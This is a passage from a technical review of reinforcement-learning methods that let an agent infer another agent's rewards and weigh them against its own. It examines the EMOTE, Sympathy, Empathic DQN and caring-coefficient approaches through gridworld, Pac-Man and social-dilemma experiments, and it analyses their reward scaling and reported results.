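Senadeera and colleagues show several empathetic states from the end of training for each game. In these states, the learning agent's pellets fairly consistently turned into floor, and the independent agent's pellets took on the learning agent's colour. This has much the same effect as the swap in the example, because the independent agent has no use for the learning agent's pellets. Senadeera and colleagues suspect that floor works better than a swap because the learning agent has crossed a lot of floor and values it accurately, but has had less experience of the other agent's pellets, which disappear when eaten.

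In Assistive 1, the button either stayed unchanged or turned into a door or one of the independent agent's pellets. Senadeera and colleagues take this to mean that the network matched the button, which the independent agent can't use, with things irrelevant to the learning agent's rewards. An unchanged button doesn't quite fit this reading, because the learning agent loses a point by stepping on one.

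In Assistive 2, the button sometimes turned into one of the learning agent's pellets, as Senadeera and colleagues expected. The independent agent walks towards the door, where the button is, the way the learning agent walks towards a pellet. Treating the button as a pellet predicts the independent agent's movements well but gets its values wrong, because the agent can use the pellet behind the door but not the button in front of it.

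Anyone who looks at the altered grid can spot this mistake. This is an advantage over CSI, which gives scores without a picture. But the pictures are only examples, and neither version of the paper reports how often the network made each change.

In the adversarial games, the button usually vanished from the empathetic state, while the button's status was roughly reversed. The table gives the average status in that state.

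| Game and version of EMOTE | When the true status was 0 | When the true status was 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial 1, feature by feature | 0.76 ± 0.11 | 0.24 ± 0.11 |
| Adversarial 1, whole state at once | 0.785 ± 0.09 | 0.215 ± 0.10 |
| Adversarial 2, feature by feature | 0.85 ± 0.32 | 0.15 ± 0.32 |
| Adversarial 2, whole state at once | 0.88 ± 0.16 | 0.12 ± 0.16 |

The distance term favours leaving the status unchanged, so the network would learn to change it only if doing so helped predict the independent agent's moves. Changing it does help, because the two agents run away at opposite values of the status. Although its training didn't specify what the status means, the network seems to have learned which agent is dangerous at a given moment, at least as far as this shows in who runs from whom.

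In Adversarial 1, the reversal is only about three-quarters complete. The status is always 0 or 1 in actual play, so the learning agent has never experienced a status of 0.76, and the values it assigns to such a state are a kind of interpolation.

The two averages in each row add up to 1, and their margins are almost the same. Independent measurements would be unlikely to match like this four times. More likely, the network reverses the status to the same degree in both directions, and the second column adds little to the evidence in the first.

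The average of 0.85 in Adversarial 2 looks like a stronger reversal than in Adversarial 1, but the spread is wide. If the margin of 0.32 is a standard deviation, it is close to 0.36, the maximum for numbers between 0 and 1 with this average. The network would then have reversed the status almost completely in most cases and hardly at all in the others.

### Whether the inferred reward is unique

In the 2024 version, Senadeera and colleagues claim that EMOTE infers a unique reward function and so overcomes the ambiguity of IRL. They argue that each action-value function corresponds to exactly one reward function, so once Q_learn converges, the independent agent's inferred values and rewards do too. But CSI uses the same correspondence and is still ambiguous. The difficulty is in choosing an action-value function for the other agent. EMOTE does this by assumption, in effect normalising the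 other agent's values to the same level and scale as the learning agent's.

The result is correct only if the two agents are analogous, and the two versions of the paper define "analogous" differently. The preprint's definition, given earlier, is about behaviour, which an observer can check. In the 2024 version, two agents are analogous if, for every feature that one values, there is a feature that the other values to a similar degree. An observer can't establish this by watching the agents, because an agent that gets 1 point for a yellow pellet and an agent that gets 100 will take the same route if their other rewards also differ by a factor of 100. EMOTE would infer roughly 10 points for both, because the learning agent gets 10 for its own pellets.

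Even for analogous agents, more than one state can meet the definition of an empathetic state. A green pellet one step to the left and one four steps to the left can both make left the best move, but Q_learn gives them different values. The distance term narrows the choice, but the outcome still depends on δ, the design of the network and how training went. In the assistive games, the two versions of EMOTE and a hand-coded benchmark all inferred positive rewards of different sizes for the independent agent's pellets.

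The copy of Q_learn also reflects the learning agent's ability to open doors, so it may overestimate the prospects of an agent that can't. The hand-coded benchmark avoids this by hiding the button as well as swapping the pellets. EMOTE has to learn from the independent agent's behaviour that the button is no use to that agent.

Senadeera and colleagues expect EMOTE to suit pairs such as opposing football players, who value goals in the same way, or a vacuuming robot and a mopping robot. They expect it to fail when the independent agent's goals are more varied than the learning agent's, or when the two agents' goals have little in common. If the independent agent collects gems worth 1, 5 and 50 points and the learning agent knows only 10-point pellets, the learning agent has to represent every gem as pellets and will probably lose their relative values. If the independent agent is exploring,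 the network could draw a pellet in whichever unexplored corner that agent is heading for. The predicted moves might then be quite accurate even though the inferred reward was completely wrong.

Adversarial 2 comes close to the second case, because EMOTE has to model a dedicated hunter using the values of an agent with only a minor interest in hunting.

### Empathic DQN

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, introduced the golden-rule approach mentioned earlier, which assumes that the other agent shares the learning agent's values. Their method, Empathic DQN, constructs a state in which the two agents have changed places and applies the learning agent's own Q to it. (They note a similarity to Self Other-Modeling, in which an agent infers another's hidden goal by using a model of itself.) The learning agent then trains a separate action-value function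 towards the target

β · y + (1 − β) · γ · max Q(s_swap, a′),

where y is its ordinary target, made up of its own reward and the discounted value of its next state, and s_swap is that next state with the agents' places exchanged. The selfishness weight β runs from 0 to 1. Nothing in the formula depends on what the other agent wants or how it behaves, apart from where it is.

In one of two tests, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns 1 point for each step it survives, up to 500 steps. When they collide, the one that was above or to the right harms the other. The episode ends if the robot is harmed, whereas a harmed cat leaves the room. Robots with a lower β harmed the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps on average, because harming the cat removes the only danger in the room. They eventually learned to survive without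 harming it.

In the other test, a robot and a human who moves at random can collect nine batteries. Each gets 1 point for their first battery, 0.9 for their second, and so on. Robots with a lower β left more batteries for the human. The points were most evenly divided when β was 0.5, and at 0.25 the robot scored less than the human.

In both tests, the other agent shares the robot's values by design. The batteries are worth the same to both, and the researchers treat harm as equally bad for the robot and the cat. So the tests don't show what happens when the agents' values differ. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall, while a cat would not. They suggest learning which rewards carry over to which agents, and letting the other agent signal when it has suffered a large loss. They hand-coded the swap between the agents,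 and their code used the cat's position even when the robot could not see the cat.

Empathic DQN does not rely on the other agent's behaviour, which helps when that behaviour reveals little about what the agent values. The cat moves at random, so IRL could not infer from its movements that harm makes it worse off, but Empathic DQN still learns to spare it. Bussmann and colleagues suggest using their method as a starting assumption when an agent meets a new kind of agent, and combining it with IRL. EMOTE does something similar with δ. When δ is near 1, the learning agent's own values carry over almost unchanged, and lower settings let the other agent's behaviour modify them.

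### Finding an agent that nobody has labelled

CSI, EMOTE and Empathic DQN must all be told which object on the grid is the other agent, and CSI and EMOTE must also be told which action it took at each step. *Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) describes a system designed to work without this information. The system receives only a series of observations of the whole grid and has to infer the policy of an agent somewhere on it.

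The idea is that an agent can detect other agents by testing whether its own way of acting predicts what happens around it. Kuhn and colleagues first train an agent on one game. This agent has a network that converts observations into world states, a model of how its actions change those states, and a Q-network. A second system starts with copies of these networks and watches a different agent play a different game. It predicts the next world state for each action that an agent might take, and weights each prediction by the probability of the action:

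P(s′ | s) = Σ P(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a).

Training brings this prediction closer to what happens. Some penalties keep the networks close to their starting point, and another pushes the system to choose one action at each step instead of spreading probability across several.

In the experiment, the learning agent had already learned to collect three pieces of food on a 15-by-15 grid. The agent it watched was heading for the lower-left edge, while a decoy moved at random. Kuhn and colleagues then had the learning agent play the edge game using the Q-values it had learned by watching. Averaged over five runs, its score after 35 episodes was far better than a random walk's and close to that of the agent it had watched. To do this, it had to move away from its initial food-seeking values, which Empathic DQN cannot do, and avoid learning from the decoy.

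The evidence that the system detected the agent is indirect, because Kuhn and colleagues measured how well it imitated the agent and did not ask it to identify the agent. They tested it with only one decoy and a fully visible grid, and they chose a starting agent with the same structure as the observed agent. The system also produces a policy rather than rewards that a learning agent could weigh against its own. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that a system that combined another agent's policy with its own would tend to care for that agent, but they have not yet built one.

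This method could also miss agents that a considerate robot ought to notice. The cat in Bussmann and colleagues' experiment moves at random, as the decoy does, so a robot using this method would probably treat the cat as part of the background.

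## Putting two agents' rewards on one scale and weighing them

A learning agent that has inferred the independent agent's rewards still has to decide how many of its own points one of the other agent's points is worth. It cannot work this out by watching the other agent, because behaviour does not reveal the scale of an agent's rewards. Suppose the learning agent would lose 5 points by opening a door that lets the other agent reach one more pellet. If it adds the two agents' points together, it should open the door if the pellet is worth 10 points to the other agent and leave it shut if the pellet is worth 1.

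*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) calls the difference in scale between agents' rewards a classic philosophical problem. Any method that combines two agents' rewards needs a rule for comparing them. Designers cannot confirm this rule from behaviour, so they have to choose it on other grounds.

### Equal totals

In 2022, Senadeera and colleagues chose to make the two agents' totals equal. They add up the absolute values of the learning agent's rewards, a sum known as the l1 norm, and do the same for the inferred rewards. They then multiply every inferred reward by the ratio of the two sums:

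L = (|r₁| + … + |rₙ|) / (|r̂₁| + … + |r̂ₙ|).

They chose this rule for its simplicity and credit it to Noothigattu and colleagues, who had used it for a less demanding purpose. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018) uses IRL to infer reward weights from demonstrations of Pac-Man in which the player avoids eating ghosts. It then scales these weights to about the same l1 norm as the game's original rewards of 10, 500, 200 and −500 points, and trains a policy on them. Both sets of rewards belong to the same player, and scaling the inferred rewards doesn't change which policy is best for them alone. In the 2022 games, the rule is used to compare the rewards of two different agents, and the result affects what the learning agent does.

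The learning agent's rewards in Pac-Man are 10, 50, 100, −500 and −1, so their norm, the sum of their absolute values, is 661. In the Gridworlds they are 10 for a pellet, 5 for winning, −1 for the door and −1 for a step, which gives 17. The 5 seems to belong in this sum, even though the "win" in the list of features is the independent agent's. Without it, the norm would be 12, which is too small because the absolute values of the scaled weights for Gridworld 1 add up to 15.6, and averaging over several runs can lower such a total but never raise it. A norm of 17 is consistent with that total.

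The independent agent's total stakes are therefore about 39 times larger in Pac-Man than in the Gridworlds, whatever that agent values. The learning agent's rewards grow by the same factor, so their relative weight within each game stays the same. But the rule assumes the two agents have equal amounts at stake, so an agent that barely cares about anything in the game gets the same total as one that cares a great deal. If the designers doubled Pac-Man's penalty for dying, the norm would rise to 1,161 and the ghost would seem to mind being harmed 76 per cent more, even though nothing about the ghost had changed.

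### What the scaled rewards were

The tables give the scaled rewards that Senadeera and colleagues report for the independent agent, next to the learning agent's own.

| Event in the Gridworlds | Learning agent's own reward | Inferred, Gridworld 1 | Inferred, Gridworld 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agent eats a pellet | 0 | 1.2 ± 0.4 | 3.2 ± 0.7 |
| Learning agent eats a pellet | +10 | −1.7 ± 0.5 | −3.3 ± 0.8 |
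| Door | −1 | 10.8 ± 1.3 | −2.3 ± 0.9 |
| Win | +5 | −0.02 ± 0.6 | 0.2 ± 1.0 |
| Step | −1 | −1.9 ± 0.6 | −4.2 ± 0.8 |

| Event in Pac-Man | Learning agent's own reward | Inferred, Tiny | Inferred, Small Classic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man eats a pellet | +10 | −29 ± 14 | −17 ± 20 |
| Pac-Man wins | +100 | −14 ± 18 | −17 ± 21 |
| Pac-Man harms the ghost | +50 | −290 ± 29 | −150 ± 38 |
| The ghost kills Pac-Man | −500 | 28 ± 10 | 75 ± 14 |
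| Step | −1 | −257 ± 26 | −224 ± 28 |

Some of these numbers make sense. The prisoner in Gridworld 1 gains from an open door, and the ghost dislikes being harmed and likes catching Pac-Man. The step weight in Pac-Man is harder to understand. In the Tiny maze, the inferred ghost loses almost as much from one ordinary round as from being attacked, and that loss is about nine times what it gains by catching Pac-Man.

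With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless game would be worth −2,570 points to a ghost with these rewards. The rewards can therefore explain why the ghost chases Pac-Man, but mainly as a way to end the game. A quick win for Pac-Man would be almost as good for the ghost, since that also ends the game and the ghost loses only 14 points.

The step weight may mostly reflect the arbitrary level of CSI's scores rather than anything about the ghost, and the l1 rule would then distort the other weights too. In the Tiny maze, the step weight takes up about 42 per cent of the total. If it were zero and the rule rescaled the other four weights to 661, harm would come out at about −531 instead of −290, so this error may have nearly halved how much the ghost appears to care about being left alone.

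The rule also doesn't account for how often events happen. Most of Pac-Man's 661 points come from the penalty for dying, which can happen only once in an episode. When the ghost has the same total but much of it is assigned to an event that happens every round, the ghost has far more at stake over a whole game than Pac-Man does.

If each event had the same sign in every run, the absolute values of the averages would add up to 661. They add up to 618 for the Tiny maze and only 483 for Small Classic, so the ghost probably appeared to like an event in some runs and dislike the same event in others.

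In the 2024 version of *EMOTE*, Senadeera and colleagues criticise the rule themselves. When they ran the 2022 method in Adversarial 1, it inferred strong penalties for taking a step and pressing the button, too small a reward for the independent agent's pellets, and no penalty for being harmed. They suspect the l1 scaling caused these errors. It could explain the small pellet reward, since the step and button weights took up much of the total. But L is always positive, so multiplying by it can't change a reward's sign, and the missing penalty for harm must come from the inference itself.

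They also object that the rule can combine only two reward functions. But one can scale several agents' rewards separately, as they did for the older IRL methods in their three-agent game. The learning agent's training reward there was λ times its own reward plus (1 − λ) times the sum of the other two agents' inferred rewards. With λ at 0.5, the other two agents' rewards together then have twice the total of the learning agent's own.

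### Letting the weight depend on the situation

Once the rewards are on one scale, the learning agent of 2022 trains on the mixture

R_mix = β · R + (1 − β) · L · R̂_indep,

where R is its own reward for the round, R̂_indep is the other agent's inferred reward for the same round, and β is the selfishness weight. Senadeera and colleagues use a sympathy function to set β afresh for every move, so that the learning agent is less generous when benefiting the other would badly hurt it.

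The function looks at the state just after the learning agent's move and asks which agent has the better prospects. The difference is

D(s) = max Q̂_indep(s, a) − max Q_selfish(s, a),

where Q̂_indep comes from CSI and Q_selfish is an action-value function that the learning agent trains on its own rewards alone. A separate network predicts the state that each available move would have led to. Dividing D for the actual state by the largest absolute value of D among the predicted states gives ρ, which should lie between −1 and 1. Then

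β = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · ρ)).

Suppose four moves lead to states where D is 20, 5, −10 and −40. The move to −40 leaves the other agent much worse off than the learning agent, so ρ is −1 and, with c = 1, β is 0.27. For the move to 20, ρ is 0.5 and β is 0.62. The function therefore gives more weight to whichever agent has the worse prospects.

The designers choose c, which controls how sharply β responds to differences in prospects. When c is 0, β is always 0.5. When c is 5, β can range from almost 0 to almost 1, and small differences in prospects can move it from one end of that range to the other. Senadeera and colleagues recommend setting c to 1. The table lists their average β for four events and the range that the formula allows.

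| c | Allowed range | Door, Gridworld 1 | Door, Gridworld 2 | Harming the ghost, Tiny | Being killed, Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38–0.62 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.27–0.73 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.05–0.95 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.01–0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

The β for being killed is well outside the range at the two lower settings. At c = 1, a β of 0.86 requires a ρ of about 1.8. A ρ that high is possible only if the network that predicts the next state is wrong, and it seems to have underestimated how bad the fatal moves were. The error happens to help by making Pac-Man more protective of itself, but it means the function doesn't work quite as its formula suggests.

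The units pose a more serious problem. In the published formulas, L multiplies the inferred rewards but not Q̂_indep, so D subtracts the learning agent's points from a classifier's scores. Those scores are often only a few units apart, while Pac-Man's prospects can drop by hundreds of points when the ghost is close. D would then depend mostly on Pac-Man's own prospects. Even if all of the ghost's scores were replaced with zero, β would still be high when Pac-Man is about to die and low when it has just removed the danger by attacking. The sensible-looking values of β are therefore weak evidence that the learning agent understands the ghost's prospects.

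### Three events worked through

The mixed rewards below are calculations from the published averages at c = 1, not results that Senadeera and colleagues report. The calculations leave out any other feature active in the same round.

| Event | Own reward | Scaled inferred reward | β | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the door, Gridworld 1 | −1 | 10.8 | 0.29 | 0.29 × (−1) + 0.71 × 10.8 ≈ +7.4 |
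| Harming the ghost, Tiny | +50 | −290 | 0.27 | 0.27 × 50 + 0.73 × (−290) ≈ −198 |
| Being killed, Tiny | −500 | 28 | 0.86 | 0.86 × (−500) + 0.14 × 28 ≈ −426 |

Mixing the two agents' rewards turns a small penalty for opening the door into a reward, and turns a bonus for attacking into a large penalty. Being killed is still very bad for Pac-Man, even though the ghost gains from it.

This pattern does not require β to change. With β fixed at 0.5, the three events come to +4.9, −120 and −236, the same signs as with a varying β. Harming the ghost stays unattractive at any β below about 0.85, because the inferred penalty is nearly six times the bonus. The pattern in these examples comes mostly from the size of the inferred rewards. Varying β mainly protects Pac-Man, since a fixed weight of 0.27 would reduce the penalty for dying to about 115 points.

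The omitted step feature can matter a lot. Senadeera and colleagues give no β for ordinary steps, but at 0.5 each step in the Tiny maze would lower Pac-Man's reward by about 129 points. With a discount factor of 0.9, four steps would then lower it more than being killed would. Even at 0.73, the highest β the formula allows, nine steps would do the same. An agent trained on exactly these rewards would have a reason to run into the ghost, yet the sympathetic Pac-Man had high win rates. The step feature may have been active less often than its description suggests, or the inferred weights may have reached these values only late in training.

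In Gridworld 2, the door's negative weight applies in every round that the door is open, which lowers the learning agent's reward by about 1 point a round when β is 0.57. When the independent agent eats a pellet, β averages 0.32 and the mixed reward rises by about 2.2 points. Senadeera and colleagues attribute the door-opening in this layout to the pellet reward, but on these averages one extra pellet offsets only about two rounds with the door open.

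The learning agent's own pellets can also become unattractive. The independent agent's inferred reward for them in Gridworld 2 is −3.3, so a 10-point pellet lowers the mixed reward when β is below about 0.25. This fits Senadeera and colleagues' finding that higher values of c, which lower β, made the learning agent win less often.

### Fixed weights on known rewards

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues avoid the problem of inference by giving the learning agent a list of reward functions that the other agent might have, with a probability for each. In the version where two agents act at the same time, the learning agent trains on

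R_mix = α₁ · R₁ + α₂ · E[R₂],

where R₁ is its own reward, E[R₂] is the other's expected reward, and α₁ and α₂ are fixed "caring coefficients". These don't have to add up to 1. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could also set them to make an agent harm others.

In their experiment, two agents each need a hammer, some wood and the only key to a factory in order to make a box. The second agent follows a fixed policy. When α₁ is 1, the learning agent's best policy depends on α₂ as follows.

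| α₂ | What the learning agent does | Its own reward | The other's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. Returning the key lowers the learning agent's reward by 1 point and raises the other agent's by 90, so it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Waiting lowers the learning agent's reward by another 8 points and raises the other agent's by 8, so it is worthwhile only if α₂ exceeds 1. Waiting leaves the combined total unchanged at −58.

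These thresholds have a clear meaning only if the two agents' points are comparable. If the second agent's designers had divided all its rewards by ten, it would behave the same way, but the learning agent would need an α₂ of 0.11 to return the key and 10 to wait. The coefficient then acts as both a conversion rate and a measure of concern. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest using it to correct for differences in scale, but acknowledge that the right value may be difficult to find.

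Another of their examples shows how an error of scale could hurt a third party. Three agents are heading for an exit and lose 1 point for each step. The shortest path crosses agent 2's garden, and agent 2 loses 20 points when someone walks through it. An acting agent that gives agent 2 a coefficient of 0 crosses the garden, and one that uses 1 walks around it. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces agent 3 to take the longer route. It would do the same with a coefficient of 1 if it overestimated agent 2's loss as 200 points. An agent that greatly overestimates one neighbour's losses may look very considerate while making everyone else worse off.

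### Using one's own values as the scale

EMOTE needs no conversion factor, because the learning agent takes the other agent's values from a copy of its own action-value function. In the preprint, Senadeera and colleagues present this as a way to give the two agents' analogous features similar reward ranges. In their 2024 experiments, EMOTE inferred similar rewards in the two assistive layouts, while the 2022 method's reward for pressing the button changed sign from one layout to the other.

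In effect, EMOTE equalizes the values of matching events instead of the totals. A large step weight can no longer shrink the weight on harm just by taking up part of a fixed total. But if the designers doubled the learning agent's penalty for being harmed, the agent would probably attribute about twice the loss to its neighbour too.

EMOTE may help the sympathy function even more than it helps the mixed reward. It expresses both agents' prospects in the learning agent's points, so taking the difference between them no longer means comparing points with classifier scores.

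*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses the golden-rule approach in games where every agent is learning. Each agent trains a model to predict its own reward from what it observes and does. It then applies this model to what another agent observes and does, to estimate the reward it would have received in the other's place. Unlike IRL, this doesn't require the other agent to act sensibly. In the main experiments, all agents get the same rewards for the same events, so an accurate model also predicts the other agent's actual reward.

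An agent can use these estimates to adjust its own reward. A benevolent agent adds a multiple of the others' average outcome, while an inequity-averse agent loses reward for being ahead of or behind others. Mohamed and colleagues also tried leaving the reward unchanged and using the estimates to set how strongly training reinforces each action.

One of their games, Escape Room, has five agents. Three must each pull a lever, losing 1 point, before the other two can leave and earn 10 points each, so the best possible total is 17. Selfish agents scored about 0. Inequity-averse agents reached 17 whether they used their own reward models or saw the others' true rewards.

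In Clean Up, agents earn a point for each apple they eat, but apples grow only if someone cleans a river, which earns nothing. Five inequity-averse agents that could see one another's true rewards earned 964 points in total, and the worst-off agent earned 96. Agents that used estimated rewards and a forecast of each agent's future rewards earned 1,353 in total, and the worst-off agent earned about 250.

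Mohamed and colleagues suspect that the forecast caused the difference, though they did not test this directly. An agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor if the others count only its past rewards, even though apples will soon grow for it. A shared scale is therefore not enough for a fair comparison, because the result also depends on whether agents compare past rewards or expected future ones. The sympathy function also compares expected future rewards. But forecasts can be misleading, and when each agent could see only a small part of the map, adding forecasts reduced the Clean Up harvest to zero, even for agents that knew the true rewards.

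A wide range of values also caused problems in Commons Harvest, where seven agents share apples that stop growing back if they pick a patch bare. An agent can fire a beam that makes its target lose 50 points, and this penalty dominated what the reward models learned. Benevolent agents that relied on their own models earned a combined 416 points, compared with 657 for those that saw the true rewards.

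Before using the estimates to adjust training, Mohamed and colleagues standardised each agent's scores by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. They intended this to let one weight work across games with very different rewards. For benevolent agents, the tuned weights were 3 in Escape Room with five agents, 2 in Clean Up with three, and 3 in Clean Up with seven. For benevolent agents that added the others' true rewards to their own, the tuned weights were 1, 0.01 and 0.03. The difference between the two sets of weights is large, although the tuning criteria were not the same throughout.

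Standardising improves on the l1 rule by removing any penalty that is the same in every round. It shares the rule's main weakness, though, because it gives an agent whose rewards vary by 1 point as much weight as an agent whose rewards vary by 100.

For repeated games of Escape Room, Mohamed and colleagues also had each agent track everyone's average returns, so that those who had been ahead would value further gains less. They measured how far ahead an agent was as a/(a + k), where a is its average lead over the others and k is its own average return plus the mean of the others', all taken as absolute values. If two agents average 6 and 2 points, the leader is ahead by 4/(4 + 8), or one third. Multiplying both averages by 100 gives the same answer, so the measure works across games with different reward scales. But it doesn't correct for differences in scale between agents. If each of the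 second agent's points were worth five of the first's, its average would be equivalent to 10 of the first agent's points, and the supposed leader would be behind.

Mohamed and colleagues made apples in Clean Up worth 2 points to two of the five agents and 1 point to the rest. Each agent's reward model valued everyone's apples at what they were worth to that agent. Even so, under every social preference, the worst-off agent earned more when agents used their own models than when they saw the true rewards. With inequity aversion, for example, it earned 224 points instead of 117.

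But no group, whether it used true or estimated rewards, took the different values into account when dividing the apples. The two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others, so they earned about twice as much. Self-reference could do little harm here, because even the agents with true rewards did not act on the difference. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that a proper test would need agents that respond to such differences when they can see them, such as agents with true rewards and a strong aversion to being ahead.

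## What agents did in the assistive and adversarial games

Learning agents trained on a mixture of their own rewards and the other agent's inferred rewards were more considerate than the selfish baseline in almost every game. But the size of the effect varied widely, and in one adversarial game these agents won far less often than the baseline.

### Pac-Man and the Gridworlds

In the 2022 experiments, with c set to 1, the sympathetic Pac-Man harmed the ghost less often than the selfish one did. It also won more often and earned more of its own points. Senadeera and colleagues plot these results as training curves and do not list the final rates.

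The sympathetic Pac-Man's higher score is odd, because the selfish Pac-Man trains only on that score. If it had found the policy that earns the most points, no sympathetic policy could have beaten it. Senadeera and colleagues speculate that the sympathetic policy is simpler to learn. A sympathetic Pac-Man can always avoid the ghost, while a selfish one has to run away, chase the ghost after eating a power pellet, and start running again before the effect wears off. If they are right, we can't learn much from the comparison about how many points a selfish player that had fully mastered the game would lose by showing restraint.

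They also trained agents with β fixed at various values. Some of these agents won often and rarely harmed the ghost, but others did not manage both. A designer could therefore get the desired behaviour by picking a good fixed value, but that value is hard to know in advance.

Changing c made little difference in Pac-Man except at 0, where β does not vary. Even the modest shifts in β at c = 0.5 seem to be enough.

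In Gridworld 1, the sympathetic agent collected its own pellets and opened the door. In Gridworld 2, it won about as often but opened the door slightly less often. The value of c mattered more in Gridworld 2, where higher values led the agent to open the door more often and win less often. Some fixed values of β had the same effect. At c = 5, the learning agent's own reward had a share of only 0.01 to 0.04 when the independent agent ate a pellet.

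Senadeera and colleagues argue that a reasonable c is easier to choose than a reasonable β. That fits the Pac-Man results, where most values of c worked. In the Gridworlds, the designer still has to decide how many wins to give up for a higher chance of an open door.

### Results in the four EMOTE games

In the 2024 paper, Senadeera and colleagues compare five agents in the two assistive and two adversarial games. "Sympathy" is the 2022 method. E-Feature and E-Image are versions of EMOTE. E-Feature redraws the independent agent's state feature by feature, and E-Image redraws it all at once. The benchmark replaces the Imagination Network with a hand-coded rule that swaps the colours of the two agents' pellets and hides the button. All win rates are for the learning agent.

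| Agent | Assistive 1: door opened | Assistive 1: win | Assistive 2: door opened | Assistive 2: win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.44 ± 0.15 | 0.80 ± 0.11 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.89 ± 0.08 |
| Sympathy | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.93 ± 0.05 | 0.17 ± 0.10 | 0.92 ± 0.06 |
| E-Feature | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.93 ± 0.05 | 0.40 ± 0.15 | 0.94 ± 0.05 |
| E-Image | 0.83 ± 0.11 | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.38 ± 0.15 | 0.92 ± 0.06 |
| Benchmark | 1 ± 0 | 0.93 ± 0.05 | 0.19 ± 0.11 | 0.92 ± 0.06 |

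In the adversarial games, the harm rate takes the place of the door-opening rate.

| Agent | Adversarial 1: harm | Adversarial 1: win | Adversarial 2: harm | Adversarial 2: win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.50 ± 0.15 | 0.46 ± 0.15 | 0.29 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.13 |
| Sympathy | 0.45 ± 0.15 | 0.26 ± 0.13 | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.31 ± 0.14 |
| E-Feature | 0.24 ± 0.12 | 0.40 ± 0.15 | 0.10 ± 0.08 | 0.44 ± 0.15 |
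| E-Image | 0.17 ± 0.10 | 0.41 ± 0.15 | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.47 ± 0.15 |
| Benchmark | 0.10 ± 0.07 | 0.34 ± 0.14 | 0.03 ± 0.02 | 0.33 ± 0.14 |

The paper doesn't define the ± figures, but their pattern gives a strong hint. They are widest for rates near one half and shrink for rates near 0 or 1. The standard error of a yes-or-no outcome, which measures how far an observed rate is likely to be off by chance, behaves in the same way. For ten outcomes and a rate of p, it is

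√(p(1 − p) / 10),

or about 0.16 when p is 0.5. The widest figure in either table is 0.15. The match is closer still if each ± is an average of many standard errors, each calculated from ten outcomes. That assumption reproduces every ± in both tables to within about 0.01. Perhaps Senadeera and colleagues trained ten copies of each agent, calculated the standard error across the copies at each episode, and averaged it over the last 100 episodes, the period they use for the inferred rewards.

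If so, the rates come from far more than ten episodes and may be more precise than they look. For an agent with a door-opening rate of 0.40, a standard error of 0.15 would be about right if four copies always opened the door and six never did. But if all ten copies opened it in 40 per cent of episodes, the true standard error would be less than 0.02.

The cautious reading is to take the ± figures at face value, as standard errors of the rates. The standard error of the difference between two rates is then the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. By a common rule of thumb, a difference is clear if it is at least twice its standard error.

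| Comparison | Difference | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door, Assistive 1: E-Feature against selfish | +0.55 | 0.15 | 3.7 |
| Door, Assistive 1: E-Image against selfish | +0.39 | 0.19 | 2.1 |
| Door, Assistive 2: E-Feature against selfish | +0.31 | 0.17 | 1.9 |
| Door, Assistive 2: E-Feature against Sympathy | +0.23 | 0.18 | 1.3 |
| Harm, Adversarial 1: E-Image against selfish | −0.33 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
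| Harm, Adversarial 1: E-Image against Sympathy | −0.28 | 0.18 | 1.6 |
| Harm, Adversarial 2: E-Feature against selfish | −0.19 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Win, Adversarial 2: E-Feature against selfish | −0.29 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| Win, Adversarial 2: Sympathy against selfish | −0.42 | 0.19 | 2.2 |

On this reading, EMOTE's advantage over the selfish baseline is clear only in Assistive 1. But both versions of EMOTE were more considerate than the baseline in all four games, which is some evidence of a wider advantage. Averaged over the games, E-Feature opened the door or avoided harm more often than the baseline by 33 percentage points (standard error about 8), and E-Image did so by about 30 points (standard error about 9).

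EMOTE's advantage over Sympathy is less certain. It averages about 12 points for E-Feature (standard error 7) and 8 points for E-Image (standard error 8). Senadeera and colleagues conclude that EMOTE behaved more considerately than Sympathy overall. The averages favor EMOTE, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Inferred rewards and door-opening

Senadeera and colleagues also compare the rewards that each method inferred for the independent agent. The next table shows the most important inferred reward in each game alongside what the learning agent did. The two rates for EMOTE are for E-Feature and E-Image.

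| Game | Reward inferred by Sympathy | Sympathy's rate | Reward inferred by EMOTE | EMOTE's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive 1 | Open door: strongly positive | Opened 0.99 | Open door: slightly positive | Opened 0.99, 0.83 |
| Assistive 2 | Open door: slightly negative | Opened 0.17 | Open door: slightly positive | Opened 0.40, 0.38 |
| Adversarial 1 | Being harmed: no penalty | Harmed 0.45 | Being harmed: strongly negative | Harmed 0.24, 0.17 |
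| Adversarial 2 | Being harmed: strongly negative | Harmed 0.12 | Being harmed: strongly negative | Harmed 0.10, 0.12 |

In both assistive layouts, EMOTE also assigned a positive value to the independent agent's pellets, about −1 to each step, and about 0 to the learning agent's pellets. The benchmark's value for the independent agent's pellets was closest to the 10 points that the learning agent gets for its own.

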